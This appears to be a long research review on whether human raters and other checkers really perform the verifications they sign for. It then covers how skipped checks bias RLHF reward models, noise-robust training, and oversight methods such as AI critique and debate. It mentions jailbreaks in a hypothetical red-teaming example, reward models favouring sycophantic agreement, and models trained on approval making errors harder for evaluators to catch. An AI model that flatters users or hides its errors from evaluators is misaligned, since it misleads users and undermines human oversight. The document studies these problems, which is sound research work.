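*Tracing How Annotators Think*, by Karin de Langis and colleagues, provides the most detailed record of raters at work. Their software blurred all the text on the screen except the words under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed roughly what each person read and for how long. They recruited 300 people through Prolific and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and compare ten pairs of AI responses. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, which came from the same Anthropic dataset as the responses in the swap experiment. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words.

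People reread at least one part of the material in 54% of the comparisons. They reread the response they ended up choosing in 38% of comparisons, the prompt in 26% and the rejected response in 25%. In 74% of the comparisons with any rereading, they finished on the response they chose, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a last look before submitting. Rereading is a limited check. It can expose a contradiction or a missed instruction, but rereading the answer about medieval bakers wouldn't reveal that the article it cites doesn't exist.

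People often decided before they reached the end. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected, so raters are least likely to look at sources listed at the bottom. On average, the pointer rested long enough to count as reading on only 55% of the words. People may have read some of the rest, because readers pass over words like "the" too quickly for them to be counted.

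Agreement between raters was a poor indicator of how much they had read. Raters who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words, compared with 57% for those who disagreed. Those who agreed reread more but read slightly faster (315 milliseconds per word against 338), perhaps because the choice was easier. A project that kept only the labels raters agreed on would therefore not be selecting the raters who had read the most.

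De Langis and colleagues didn't ask raters what they had read, so the study contains no verification reports to test. The closest substitute is the reason raters picked from a short list after each choice, which included "More Accurate". The researchers don't report whether people who gave this reason had read more of the responses than people who chose "More Concise". Someone could check this with the released data, but the log covers only the rating page and wouldn't show whether a rater had looked something up in another tab. The blurring may also have changed how people read. Some testers complained that it slowed them down, while others found that it helped them concentrate.

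### What raters approve when they label a summary "faithful"

To judge whether a summary is faithful to a document, raters have to compare the two, not just read the summary. A summary usually counts as faithful only if the document supports every sentence, but most datasets collect a single label for the whole summary. A rater who answers "faithful" has in effect reported checking each sentence against the document, and had everything needed to do so on the screen.

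Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether such labels follow the strict rule. Take a three-sentence summary of a council meeting. The minutes support the first two sentences, on the vote and the cost, but the third gives the wrong month for the start of the work. If 1 stands for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one, there are two ways to combine the scores:

minimum = min(1, 1, 0) = 0

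mean = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67

Under the strict rule, the minimum determines the result, so the summary fails. A rater who goes by general impression will see a mostly correct summary and may well pass it.

The datasets had no human labels for single sentences, so the researchers had five language models judge each sentence. For each model, they calculated whether the mean or the minimum of its judgments correlated better with the human label for the whole summary. The mean did better for all five models in two of the four datasets, and for three of the five models in the other two. None of the correlations was strong, with the highest at 0.47 out of a possible 1.

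The mean might also match the human labels better because of model errors, since one mistaken judgment can reduce the minimum to 0. If a model misjudges one sentence in ten, it will wrongly fail 27% of sound three-sentence summaries and 57% of sound eight-sentence ones, so the minimum would match the human labels badly even if every rater had followed the strict rule. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues calculated how inaccurate the models could be before the comparison became misleading, then had a person label 492 sentences to estimate the models' error rates. The estimates ranged from about 10% to 29%, all within the limit for the dataset concerned.

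Some summaries were labeled "faithful" although all five models had flagged a sentence as unsupported, and these are more informative. A person reviewed up to 25 of them from each dataset.

| Dataset | Share of "faithful" summaries with a sentence flagged by all five models | Reviewed sentences that really were unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
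| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of the share of approved summaries that contain an error, which is about three in ten in AggreFact-Other and fewer than one in fifty in AggreFact-CNN. These figures are imprecise because so few sentences were reviewed, and they exclude any error that at least one of the models missed. The rates differ too much between datasets to support a general rate.

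HaluEval is also weaker evidence about raters than the table suggests. Its "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries from a collection of news articles, and a language model wrote the unfaithful versions. No rater read and approved each summary, so an error in a reference summary isn't a rater's mistake. That leaves AggreFact-Other as the only dataset of real ratings in which the results for all five models go in the same direction.

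Even there, a rater who passed a summary with a hidden error may never have compared the sentence containing it with the document, may have compared them and missed the problem, or may have noticed the wrong month and thought it too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people under mental load fall back on an overall impression. The reading study also makes skipping plausible, and it would help to know whether the missed errors mostly come late in the summaries. But a rater who noticed the error and still passed the summary has not made a false report by their own understanding of "faithful".

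### What users of AI answers say they do

Far more people check AI answers for their own purposes than for pay. Researchers have surveyed these users repeatedly, and most say they check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94.7% of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly said they verified its responses sometimes but not always, while 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports that 84.6% of 411 users in Kenya and Nigeria checked AI outputs against outside sources.

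Logs of what people open are very different from what people report checking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

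The two kinds of figure could both be right, because the survey figures are shares of people and the log figure is a share of visits. If each of 100 people makes 100 searches and opens a cited source after just one of them, all 100 can truthfully say that they sometimes verify AI answers, and the log will show a source opened in 1% of visits. The gap between the figures is therefore not enough to show that people vastly exaggerate how much they check.

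The surveys also count much more as a check. Warren and colleagues asked about seven steps, including discussing the topic with a friend and asking the AI how confident it was. Oyemike and colleagues counted anyone who named an outside source as a verifier, however rarely they used it, and counted people as non-verifiers mainly if they said only that they found the AI's answers satisfactory. Their respondents were mostly young, well educated and recruited through social media. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) observed people searching the web and using a chatbot. It lists comparing an answer with what one already believes as a verification tactic, although this requires no outward action. Even so, five of the participants used no verification tactic in any task.

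The log is incomplete because Pew Research Center classified only the next page a person visited. It would not show that someone asked a colleague or returned to the question later. Many searches also don't call for a check, such as those for a shop's opening hours.

The effect of the question is clearest in how many people say they "always" verify. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 1.4% said they did. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 38% said they always verified, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they didn't. The samples differ, but it is hard to believe that always checking is 27 times as common in one as in the other. One participant in the qualitative study said they were more likely to verify when a mistake would matter, when they knew little about the subject or when the answer seemed illogical. People who check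 this way have no simple frequency to report, so "always", "usually" and "sometimes" may all seem fair to them.

*Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) is one of two smaller studies of how people use cited answers. On average, participants moved their pointer over 2 sources when an AI system answered their question and 12 when they used a traditional search engine. Part of that difference is expected, because people have to look through sources to get an answer from a traditional search engine.

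*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) describes the setting closest to rating work. Twelve undergraduates used nine AI systems and were told to evaluate the accuracy of each answer, with no mention of the references. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every system. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. So even people asked to judge accuracy may leave most references alone. But the students made no claims about having opened the references, and 12 students are too few to draw strong conclusions about professional raters.

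### Words and logs from the same people

Showing that someone made a false report requires a claim and a record from the same person, so comparing a survey of one group with a log of another isn't enough. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) collected both from 199 participants, who answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. A browser extension recorded every page they visited, and a button beside the chatbot opened a web search.

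The log shows that 82 people consulted an ordinary website on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on only some, so most people either always checked or never did. Whether they looked elsewhere varied with their general trust in chatbots, but not clearly with whether the chatbot was right.

At the end, everyone had to explain in their own words how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only 33 people said they always checked, 115 described checking under certain conditions, and 51 didn't mention checking. But 82 people had checked every question, so at least 49 of them did not say they always checked. People here reported less checking than they did, whereas in surveys they reported more than the logs recorded.

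The most likely reason is that people were asked how they had decided, not what they had opened. Still, the result shows that failing to mention a check isn't evidence that someone didn't make one. The totals reveal little about how many people reported checks they hadn't made. In all, 148 people described checking at least sometimes, while about 143 opened any outside page, whether an ordinary website or another AI tool. So at least five people described checks that aren't in the log. The true number could be far higher, because Yazan and colleagues didn't compare each person's description with that person's log. Some of these people may also have honestly said that they check doubtful answers, but never come across one they doubted.

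In this experiment, the chatbot always linked to its sources, but those links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited. They nearly always ran their own search instead. A rater who did the same and wrote "sources checked" could truthfully claim to have checked the answer without having opened the source it cites. In the example of the bakers, a search might turn up a website that repeats the claim about the stamps, and the rater would not learn that the article was invented.

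The logs may be incomplete, because participants could delete pages from the record and some may have used a separate browser window to avoid being recorded. A true report of checking could therefore look false. Participants also probably checked more than they would at home, because they knew the software was recording them and the page had a search button.

Some older research compared people's general claims with their behaviour. Estrada (2007), in *UCSB Communication Professors Study Credibility and Contemporary Media*, describes work by Andrew Flanagin and Miriam Metzger in which people generally said they verified what they read on the web, but observation of their online behaviour suggested otherwise. In *Corroborating students’ self-reports of source evaluation* (2018), students described their usual practice, then researched a topic while software logged how they used sources. These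 descriptions matched the log only to a limited extent, but the students' explanations afterwards of why they trusted some sources more than others did correspond to what they had done.

This contrast matters for the theory that raters fill gaps in memory with what they usually do. A rater who reasons "I must have opened it, I always do" is relying on a belief about their own habits, which may be unreliable. People seem to answer more accurately about a task they have just finished. Neither study asked people whether they had checked a particular item, so neither shows how often such an answer would be false.

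Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had nearly everything needed to compare reported checks with recorded ones. They planted errors in a chatbot's answers, logged the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people, and asked them afterwards about their strategies. But they used these accounts to support their reading of the logs, not to look for contradictions between the two. Such contradictions would be hard to judge in one pattern they describe, where some people who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated over an answer, asked it a follow-up question and then accepted what it said. These people could sincerely say they had double-checked, even though they had consulted only the chatbot that made the mistake.

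As of early December 2026, no published study of raters or AI users seems to have both asked people after each item whether they used an outside source and logged whether they did, though this would not be difficult. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier study that asked the question, but they replaced it with a log because people might tire of it or not answer fully. Using both would have let them compare a person's report with the record for the same item in 1,194 cases.

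### What red-teamers claim

Red-teamers' reports mix claims that are easy to test with others that are nearly impossible to test. Suppose a red-teamer reports trying twelve jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions) in four languages and says that one jailbreak produced working instructions for opening a safe. The transcript will show how many jailbreaks the red-teamer tried and whether the model gave any instructions, but not whether the instructions work.

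Whether an attack succeeded is also partly a matter of opinion. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had red-teamers rate how well their own attacks had worked, then asked other people to review a sample of the transcripts. The reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. They were all reading the same conversations, so they were mainly disagreeing about what counts as harmful. A lower rating from a reviewer therefore isn't evidence that a red-teamer misremembered or falsely reported what they did.

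Claims about coverage are more like verification reports, because a red-teamer's report of finding nothing is reassuring only if the red-teamer tried the attacks it lists. Some false claims may be honest mistakes, since a red-teamer may try dozens of slightly different versions of one attack and plan others that they never send. False memories of checks seemed most plausible under these conditions, when actions are similar and some plans are not carried out. A company that stores the prompts could compare the attacks listed in a report with those in the transcripts in an afternoon. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and it is not known what share of coverage claims are false or what share are false but believed by the red-teamers who make them.

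### Signed checks in hospitals and audits

Other trades have required people to sign for their checks for much longer, and some have compared the signatures with what people did. The clearest case is surgery, where the team is supposed to go through a safety checklist aloud before, during and after an operation, confirming such things as the patient's identity, allergies and risk of blood loss. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' electronic records, where a nurse ticks off each of 28 items.

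| Stage of the checklist | Items ticked in the record | Items completed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 80% | 40% |
| Before the first cut | 95% | 47% |
| Before the patient leaves | 92% | 57% |
| All stages | 89% | 47% |

Even if staff ticked every item they completed, at least 42 of every 89 ticks (nearly half) had no matching check on the video. The team skipped the final stage entirely in nine of the 45 operations, yet it was recorded as done in 93% of the 45. At least six records must therefore describe a stage that did not take place as required. All the staff knew they were being filmed, because they had agreed to it.

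The video standard was strict, though, because an item counted only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. A nurse who silently read the patient's allergies in the record and ticked the box had made a real check, but not the spoken one the procedure calls for. The 47% figure therefore probably understates how much the staff checked, and some of the apparently false ticks would be true on a looser reading of "checked".

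In 31 of the operations, the nurse ticked nearly everything in the first stage, and 12 of its 15 items were ticked in every one of these records. In the other 14, several items were blank every time. Risk of blood loss was ticked in all 31 records of the first group and in none of the second. Staff are unlikely to have discussed blood loss in every operation in one group and never in the other. It seems more likely that some nurses ticked the whole list as a block and others left out the anaesthetists' items. If raters fill in forms the same way, a row of identical ticks is better evidence of how they use the form than of what they checked.

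Møller and colleagues compared records with video but did not ask the nurses what they believed. A nurse who ticked an item that nobody had mentioned may have known that it went unmentioned, assumed that a colleague had dealt with it, or sincerely remembered hearing it. The nurse was also signing for the whole team, so an honest mistake was easier to make than it would be for a rater reporting their own actions. Confabulation could therefore account for anywhere from none to about half of the ticks in the Copenhagen data.

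The gap seen in Copenhagen also appeared in Colorado, where hospitals reported that using the checklist was standard practice. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) had trained observers record 854 cases at ten hospitals and found that staff often fell short. Levy and colleagues (2012) described a similar contrast at an American children's hospital, where records showed full compliance but teams left out much of the list in some operations.

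People can be wrong about their own behavior even when they have no form to fill in. In 1996, James Tibballs compared doctors' estimates of how often they washed their hands with what observers saw, and the estimates were much too high. A doctor can overestimate without falsely remembering any particular wash. Few people count, and a doctor who thinks of handwashing as something they do will guess a high number. Such an estimate is more like the claim "I usually verify AI answers" than a tick for a specific patient or citation.

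When two nurses have to check a dose of medicine, both sign. Their signatures look the same whether the second nurse calculated the dose independently or heard the first nurse's figure and agreed that it sounded right. Either way, both may feel that they checked it properly. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a rater's reasons before opening the item could sincerely approve the rating without having checked it independently.

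Auditors call signing off unfinished work "premature sign-off". Researchers have mostly studied it by asking auditors, often anonymously, whether they have ever done it. Anyone who says yes knows that the signature was false, so these surveys find deliberate shortcuts but miss auditors who sincerely believe they completed the work. Comparing records with video can detect both deliberate and sincere false sign-offs, but can't tell them apart. To count the sincere ones, researchers would have to use both methods on the same signatures, and nobody in these trades seems to have done this.

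## What unverified approvals do to a reward model

When a rater skips a check, the reward model trains on the same label whether the rater lied about checking, misremembered or never promised to check. How much harm these labels do depends on whether the mistakes are random or shared across raters. One view is that the labels reflect ordinary carelessness, with some favouring the better answer and some the worse, so the mistakes mostly cancel out across thousands of pairs. The opposing view is that raters who skip checks tend to make the same mistake, because a polished answer with a hidden error looks good to almost anyone who doesn't look for the error. In that case, collecting more labels only reinforces the mistake.

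### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose careful raters would favour the correct answer in a pair with probability p, and chance then flips a share ε of the labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe the resulting labels with this formula, in which ε can differ from pair to pair:

share of labels favouring the correct answer = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Subtracting one half from this share leaves (1 − 2ε) × (p − 0.5). Flips therefore shrink the correct answer's lead but reverse it only if they affect more than half of the labels. If p is 90% and chance flips a fifth of the labels, 74% still favour the correct answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead in score falls from 2.20 points to 1.05. With 40% of labels flipped, the lead is only 0.32, but enough data will still reveal it.

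A leaning that raters share works differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may push many raters' preferences in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, but their formula fits any shared leaning. If a fraction f of the judgments shifts by an amount δ, then

share of labels favouring the correct answer = p + f × δ

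The result of this formula can fall below one half. If p is 60% and half of the judgments shift by 30 percentage points towards the wrong answer, only 45% of the labels favour the correct one. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will score the wrong answer higher.

### When skipped checks reverse the lesson

Consider only pairs in which the more polished answer contains an error that a check could reveal, like the nonexistent article about bakers. Let v be the share of judgments that rest on a real check, d the chance that a check finds the error, and q the chance that a rater who hasn't found it favours the correct answer anyway. Assume that anyone who finds the error prefers the other answer. Raters find it in v × d of the judgments and go by their impression in the rest, so

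P(correct answer preferred) = v × d + (1 − v × d) × q = q + v × d × (1 − q)

For illustration, suppose a rater who checks finds the error 90% of the time (d = 0.9), and a rater who doesn't check favours the correct answer 35% of the time (q = 0.35).

| Judgments with a real check (v) | Labels favouring the correct answer | Correct answer's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 2.26 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.59 |
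| 26% | 50% | about 0 |
| 20% | 47% | −0.13 |
| 0% | 35% | −0.62 |

The reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer when v falls below (0.5 − q) / [d × (1 − q)], which is about 0.26 here. Harder checks raise this threshold. If a check finds the error only half the time, raters must check 46% of the pairs to keep the correct answer ahead. If q is above one half, there is no threshold, and skipped checks only weaken the signal. The two views of careless labels therefore differ mainly on the value of q.

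Even a small reversal can matter once training begins. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, at the ideal end point of training, a difference in score multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(difference / λ). Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. With λ = 0.1, if the correct answer scores 0.13 points lower than the false one, the chatbot's odds of giving the false answer instead of the correct one become nearly four times what they were before training. Real training rarely reaches that end point exactly.

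An audit of overall accuracy could easily miss the problem. Suppose a tenth of the pairs in a dataset contain a hidden error, and 90% of the labels on the other pairs are right. When v drops from 95% to 20%, the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset rises only from about 10% to 14%. That looks like tolerable noise, even though most labels on the pairs with hidden errors are now wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the reward model can learn something specific to these pairs. If it can't distinguish an invented article from a real one, its score for the answer about bakers will mostly reflect how raters treated answers with citations in general. Most of those citations may be sound, so the answer with the invented one might still score high even if raters check carefully.

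### Why more raters may not help

Projects often have several people judge each pair and take the majority verdict. This works well if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. With 95% of judgments checked, the majority of five independent raters is right about 99% of the time. With 20% checked, it is right only 44% of the time, worse than the 47% for one rater. At that rate, the majority of 101 raters would be right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 about 2%.

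In the group of five, there is a 63% chance that at least one person finds the error, so the group often has the information it needs. But a vote gives that person the same weight as each of the four others who liked the citation.

Raters who work under the same conditions also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, as repeated swaps from one person did in the experiment on raters. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, count as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't cause the average shift, f × δ. Even 1,000 independent raters would produce the same shift if their working conditions or the guidelines pushed them all the same way.

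### Whether unchecked judgments favour errors

It is widely agreed that raters can fall for a fluent mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as "confidence bias" among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. It is harder to tell whether raters prefer the mistake more than half the time when it is paired with a correct answer.

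Sharma and colleagues' experiment with misconceptions comes close to measuring q, because their raters couldn't look anything up. The raters preferred truthful answers overall, which puts q above one half and is evidence against a general leaning towards errors. But that preference weakened on harder misconceptions, and the truthful answers had the advantage of explaining why the user was wrong.

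Sharma and colleagues had a reward model score the same kinds of answers, and explanations made a large difference. The model was trained partly on human preferences and had been used in training Anthropic's Claude 2. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why, the persuasive false answer scored higher for 95% of the misconceptions. When the truthful answer did explain, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still beat it 45% of the time. The 95% is probably inflated, because the researchers had used a related reward model to pick the most persuasive false answers. Still, a short correct answer without sources, like the second one about bakers, is more like the bare corrections than the full explanations.

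Another test had the reward model choose among many answers. A chatbot instructed to agree with the user wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers endorsed the falsehood. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often scored a false answer above an available truthful one.

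Agreeing with the user seems to help an answer in ordinary preference data too. Sharma and colleagues had a language model describe 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's public dataset using 23 features, then used those features to predict which response the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. An effect of that size would reverse the label only on pairs that were already close.

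Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a leaning produces a reward model that favours agreement. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and compare every answer that agrees with every answer that corrects the user. For each comparison, let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' preferences, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when

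average of log [P / (1 − P)] > 0

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still fail this condition. Suppose they win nine comparisons by 55% to 45% and lose the tenth by 5% to 95%. Each narrow win contributes 0.20 and the heavy loss −2.94, so the average is negative and correcting answers score higher. A few comparisons in which nearly all raters catch the error can outweigh many in which they lean slightly towards it.

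To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the falsehood and 64 that corrected it for each of many such prompts, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

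The reward models favoured corrections on most of the prompts, which doesn't fit the strongest version of the directional view. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for that version, in which no amount of preference data can remove the bias towards agreement because asking "which response is better?" loses too much of what raters value. More data of the same kind won't correct the models on the other prompts, though data from raters who checked the facts might.

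Neither set of experiments recorded whether raters had checked anything, so they can't show how much of the leaning comes from skipped checks. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. They expect shared misconceptions to be a bigger problem when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as Anthropic's workers did in 2022. Raters may also share a mistaken belief about the AI system itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that changing people's beliefs about what an AI agent could do changed which of its actions they preferred. Similarly, raters who hear that a chatbot rarely invents sources may all trust its citations more, though that experiment didn't involve citations.

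The values of q and d may also change, because other research has found that training on human approval can make a model's errors harder for human evaluators to catch.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

*Aligning to Illusions*, the paper with the swap experiment on raters, also reports how wrong labels affect reward models. The researcher took 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. The researcher then trained two kinds of model on the results, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unflipped labels. The training was repeated several times to average out chance differences.

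One measure was the margin, which is the score of the response people had preferred minus the score of the other response. According to a curve fitted to the results, the margin halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The factor 1 − 2ε in the formula for random flips falls to one half at 25%, between the two. The larger model may have been better at finding the pattern behind the noise, but two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

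Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the preferred response got the higher score, hardly changed at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips and by 4.5 points at 30%. We would expect this from the formula, since accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not by how much. Yet even at 10% flips, the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. The effect on chatbots may also be larger than these drops in accuracy. Xu and colleagues cite research in which a 10% increase in flips led to a 30% fall in how often the trained chatbot's answers won comparisons.

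As more labels were flipped, the models' confident correct predictions fell from 39% of the test pairs to almost none, but their confident wrong predictions didn't become more common, so the flipped labels did not teach them the opposite of what raters preferred. With half of the labels flipped, the labels no longer contained any information about preferences, yet the models still tended to score longer responses higher.

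The effect depended heavily on which labels the researcher flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while flipping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. The smaller model then ranked 40% of the test pairs differently, almost as many as with half of all labels flipped at random (44%). The larger effect of close pairs is somewhat surprising, because a wrong label on an obvious pair contradicts the rest of the data more sharply. The paper suggests that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs. If so, skipped checks could do a lot of damage on these pairs, where a single hidden error may decide which answer is better.

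The last test had each reward model choose among a chatbot's responses. The chatbot wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest from sets of 1 to 64. The model trained on unflipped labels then judged the winners. Choosing from 64 responses improved that judge's score by 0.335 when the chooser had also trained on unflipped labels, and by almost nothing when half of the chooser's labels had been flipped. All the choosers gave their own winners higher scores as the sets grew, because the highest of 64 scores is bound to exceed a typical single score, even if the scores mean nothing. A developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement with every reward model.

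These experiments are good evidence about random errors, but unverified approvals differ from random flips in several ways:

- A flip always replaces the original label, whereas a rater who skips a check often still picks the right answer. If 16.3% of labels lack a check, far fewer than 16.3% may be wrong.
- Random flips favour polished and plain answers equally. Flipping only the close pairs changes where the errors occur, but it still doesn't favour one kind of answer.
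- The test labels came from the same pool of raters, and the final judge had trained on their preferences. If those raters already shared a leaning towards polished errors, the experiment would count it as correct.

People let 91% of the swaps pass, but the swaps came after they had made their choice, so this figure is not a flip rate either. A more realistic experiment would plant errors in polished answers, vary the share of raters who must check the answers, and train a reward model on each set of labels.

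### What noise-robust training can correct

Engineers have developed several ways of training on unreliable labels, and most were designed for random flips. The best-known example is robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimization from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. If L is the usual loss for a pair and L_flipped is the loss with its label reversed, the method trains on

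corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L − ε × L_flipped] / (1 − 2ε)

This subtracts the average effect expected from random flips. It requires an estimate of the flip rate, ε, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 5% to 20% for most real annotation. At 50%, the denominator, 1 − 2ε, is zero because the labels carry no information about which answer was preferred. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the possible shortfall in the trained model grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so it is five times as large when 40% of labels are flipped as when none are.

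This correction makes matters worse when raters lean the same way. In effect, it replaces P, the observed share of labels favouring an answer, with (P − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed rate of random flips. In the example where raters check 20% of judgments, 47% of the labels favour the correct answer. An engineer who assumes 20% random flips would change this to 44.5%, and so train the chatbot to favour the error more strongly.

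Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is and how far apart their scores are. If the estimate exceeds 50%, training can reverse the label, so the method could in principle undo a shared mistake. But it has to detect the mistake from the same labels. If 47% of raters favour the correct answer, they may be nearly indifferent, with no labels flipped, or they may all favour it once they check, with 53% of the labels wrong. The labels fit both accounts equally well. Xu and colleagues also assume that noise usually comes from outside influences such as distraction rather than from errors inherent in people's decisions, which excludes much of the error that skipped checks cause.

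Another method, from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, leaves out labels that contradict those on similar examples. It worked well on labels they had deliberately flipped, and it should also help with isolated careless approvals. They acknowledge that it may fail if the noise resembles a genuine pattern, as errors shared by many raters do. If most raters approve answers with invented citations, the method may discard the labels of the few who looked the citations up and rejected the answers. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) instead changes how much each pair counts in training, also to resist flipped labels.

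Noise that researchers call systematic may not favor higher or lower ratings. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), "systematic shift" means moving a rating one step up or down with equal probability. A method that works with this noise may not work when raters all shift their ratings in the same direction.

Correcting a shared bias requires outside information about what the labels should have been. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of trusted labels with a large set of cheap ones. The trusted pairs have both kinds of label, so training can measure how the two differ and adjust for the difference on the remaining pairs. A setting *a*, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of this correction, and a share 1 − *a* of the bias remains. Full correction removes the bias but makes training depend heavily on the few trusted labels, so the method adjusts *a* during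 training.

In one test, 5% of the pairs kept their human labels. Other reward models labelled the rest, and their errors favoured certain styles of response. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting reward models.

| How often the cheap labels agreed with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
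| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Pooling all the labels helped when the cheap ones were fairly good, but below a certain quality it was better to discard the cheap ones. It isn't clear why the cheap labels in the last row raised accuracy from 66% to 71%, since they came from an untrained model and agreed with people no more often than chance.

The same approach might work with checked and unchecked human labels, although Frankel and colleagues treated all human labels as trustworthy. A project would have to choose at random which pairs to check, because raters who choose their own may pick the easy ones. The checks must also be real. If a project fills its trusted set with labels marked "sources checked" and half of those marks are false, only 64% of the trusted labels in the worked example will favour the correct answer, compared with 93.5% if every mark were true. If fewer than 26% of the checks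 were real, most of the trusted labels would favour the wrong answer, and the correction would train the reward model to prefer it.

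## AI assistance, debate and AI judges

If raters skip checks, one remedy is to have AI systems do most of the checking. Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. In critique, one model points out flaws in another's answer. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. These methods leave a person with less to check, but the remaining checks matter more because the rest of the procedure depends on them.

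### The checks that remain

When an AI critic reports a flaw, the rater still has to confirm it. If the critic says that the article cited in the answer about medieval bakers doesn't exist, the rater no longer has to suspect the citation unprompted, but still has to search for the article, because the critic may be wrong. If the critic alleges a bug, the rater has to run the code, and if it alleges a misquotation, the rater has to open the source. When the critic finds nothing, the rater must either trust it or check the whole answer. Critiques do seem to help. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research from 2022 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

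Debate can narrow the person's task to a single step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little a judge would have to read if the question could be settled by a long computation made of simple logical operations. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every operation. The other, Bob, either accepts her work or points to one operation whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge looks only at that operation, so that

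bits the judge must read ≤ log₂(number of operations) + 3

For about a million operations, this comes to 23 bits. Twenty identify the operation Bob disputes, and the other three are Alice's result and its two inputs. The proof assumes that an honest debater plays perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge skips the check and sides with Bob, a false accusation can defeat a correct computation. If the judge sides with Alice instead, her errors get through.

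Debates in ordinary language are messier. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the debaters repeatedly narrow their dispute to a smaller point, and people judge only the last one. A judge who sees only that point can't notice that a debater has used the same word in different senses elsewhere. An argument may also contain a flaw that neither debater can find, so neither can point it out to the judge.

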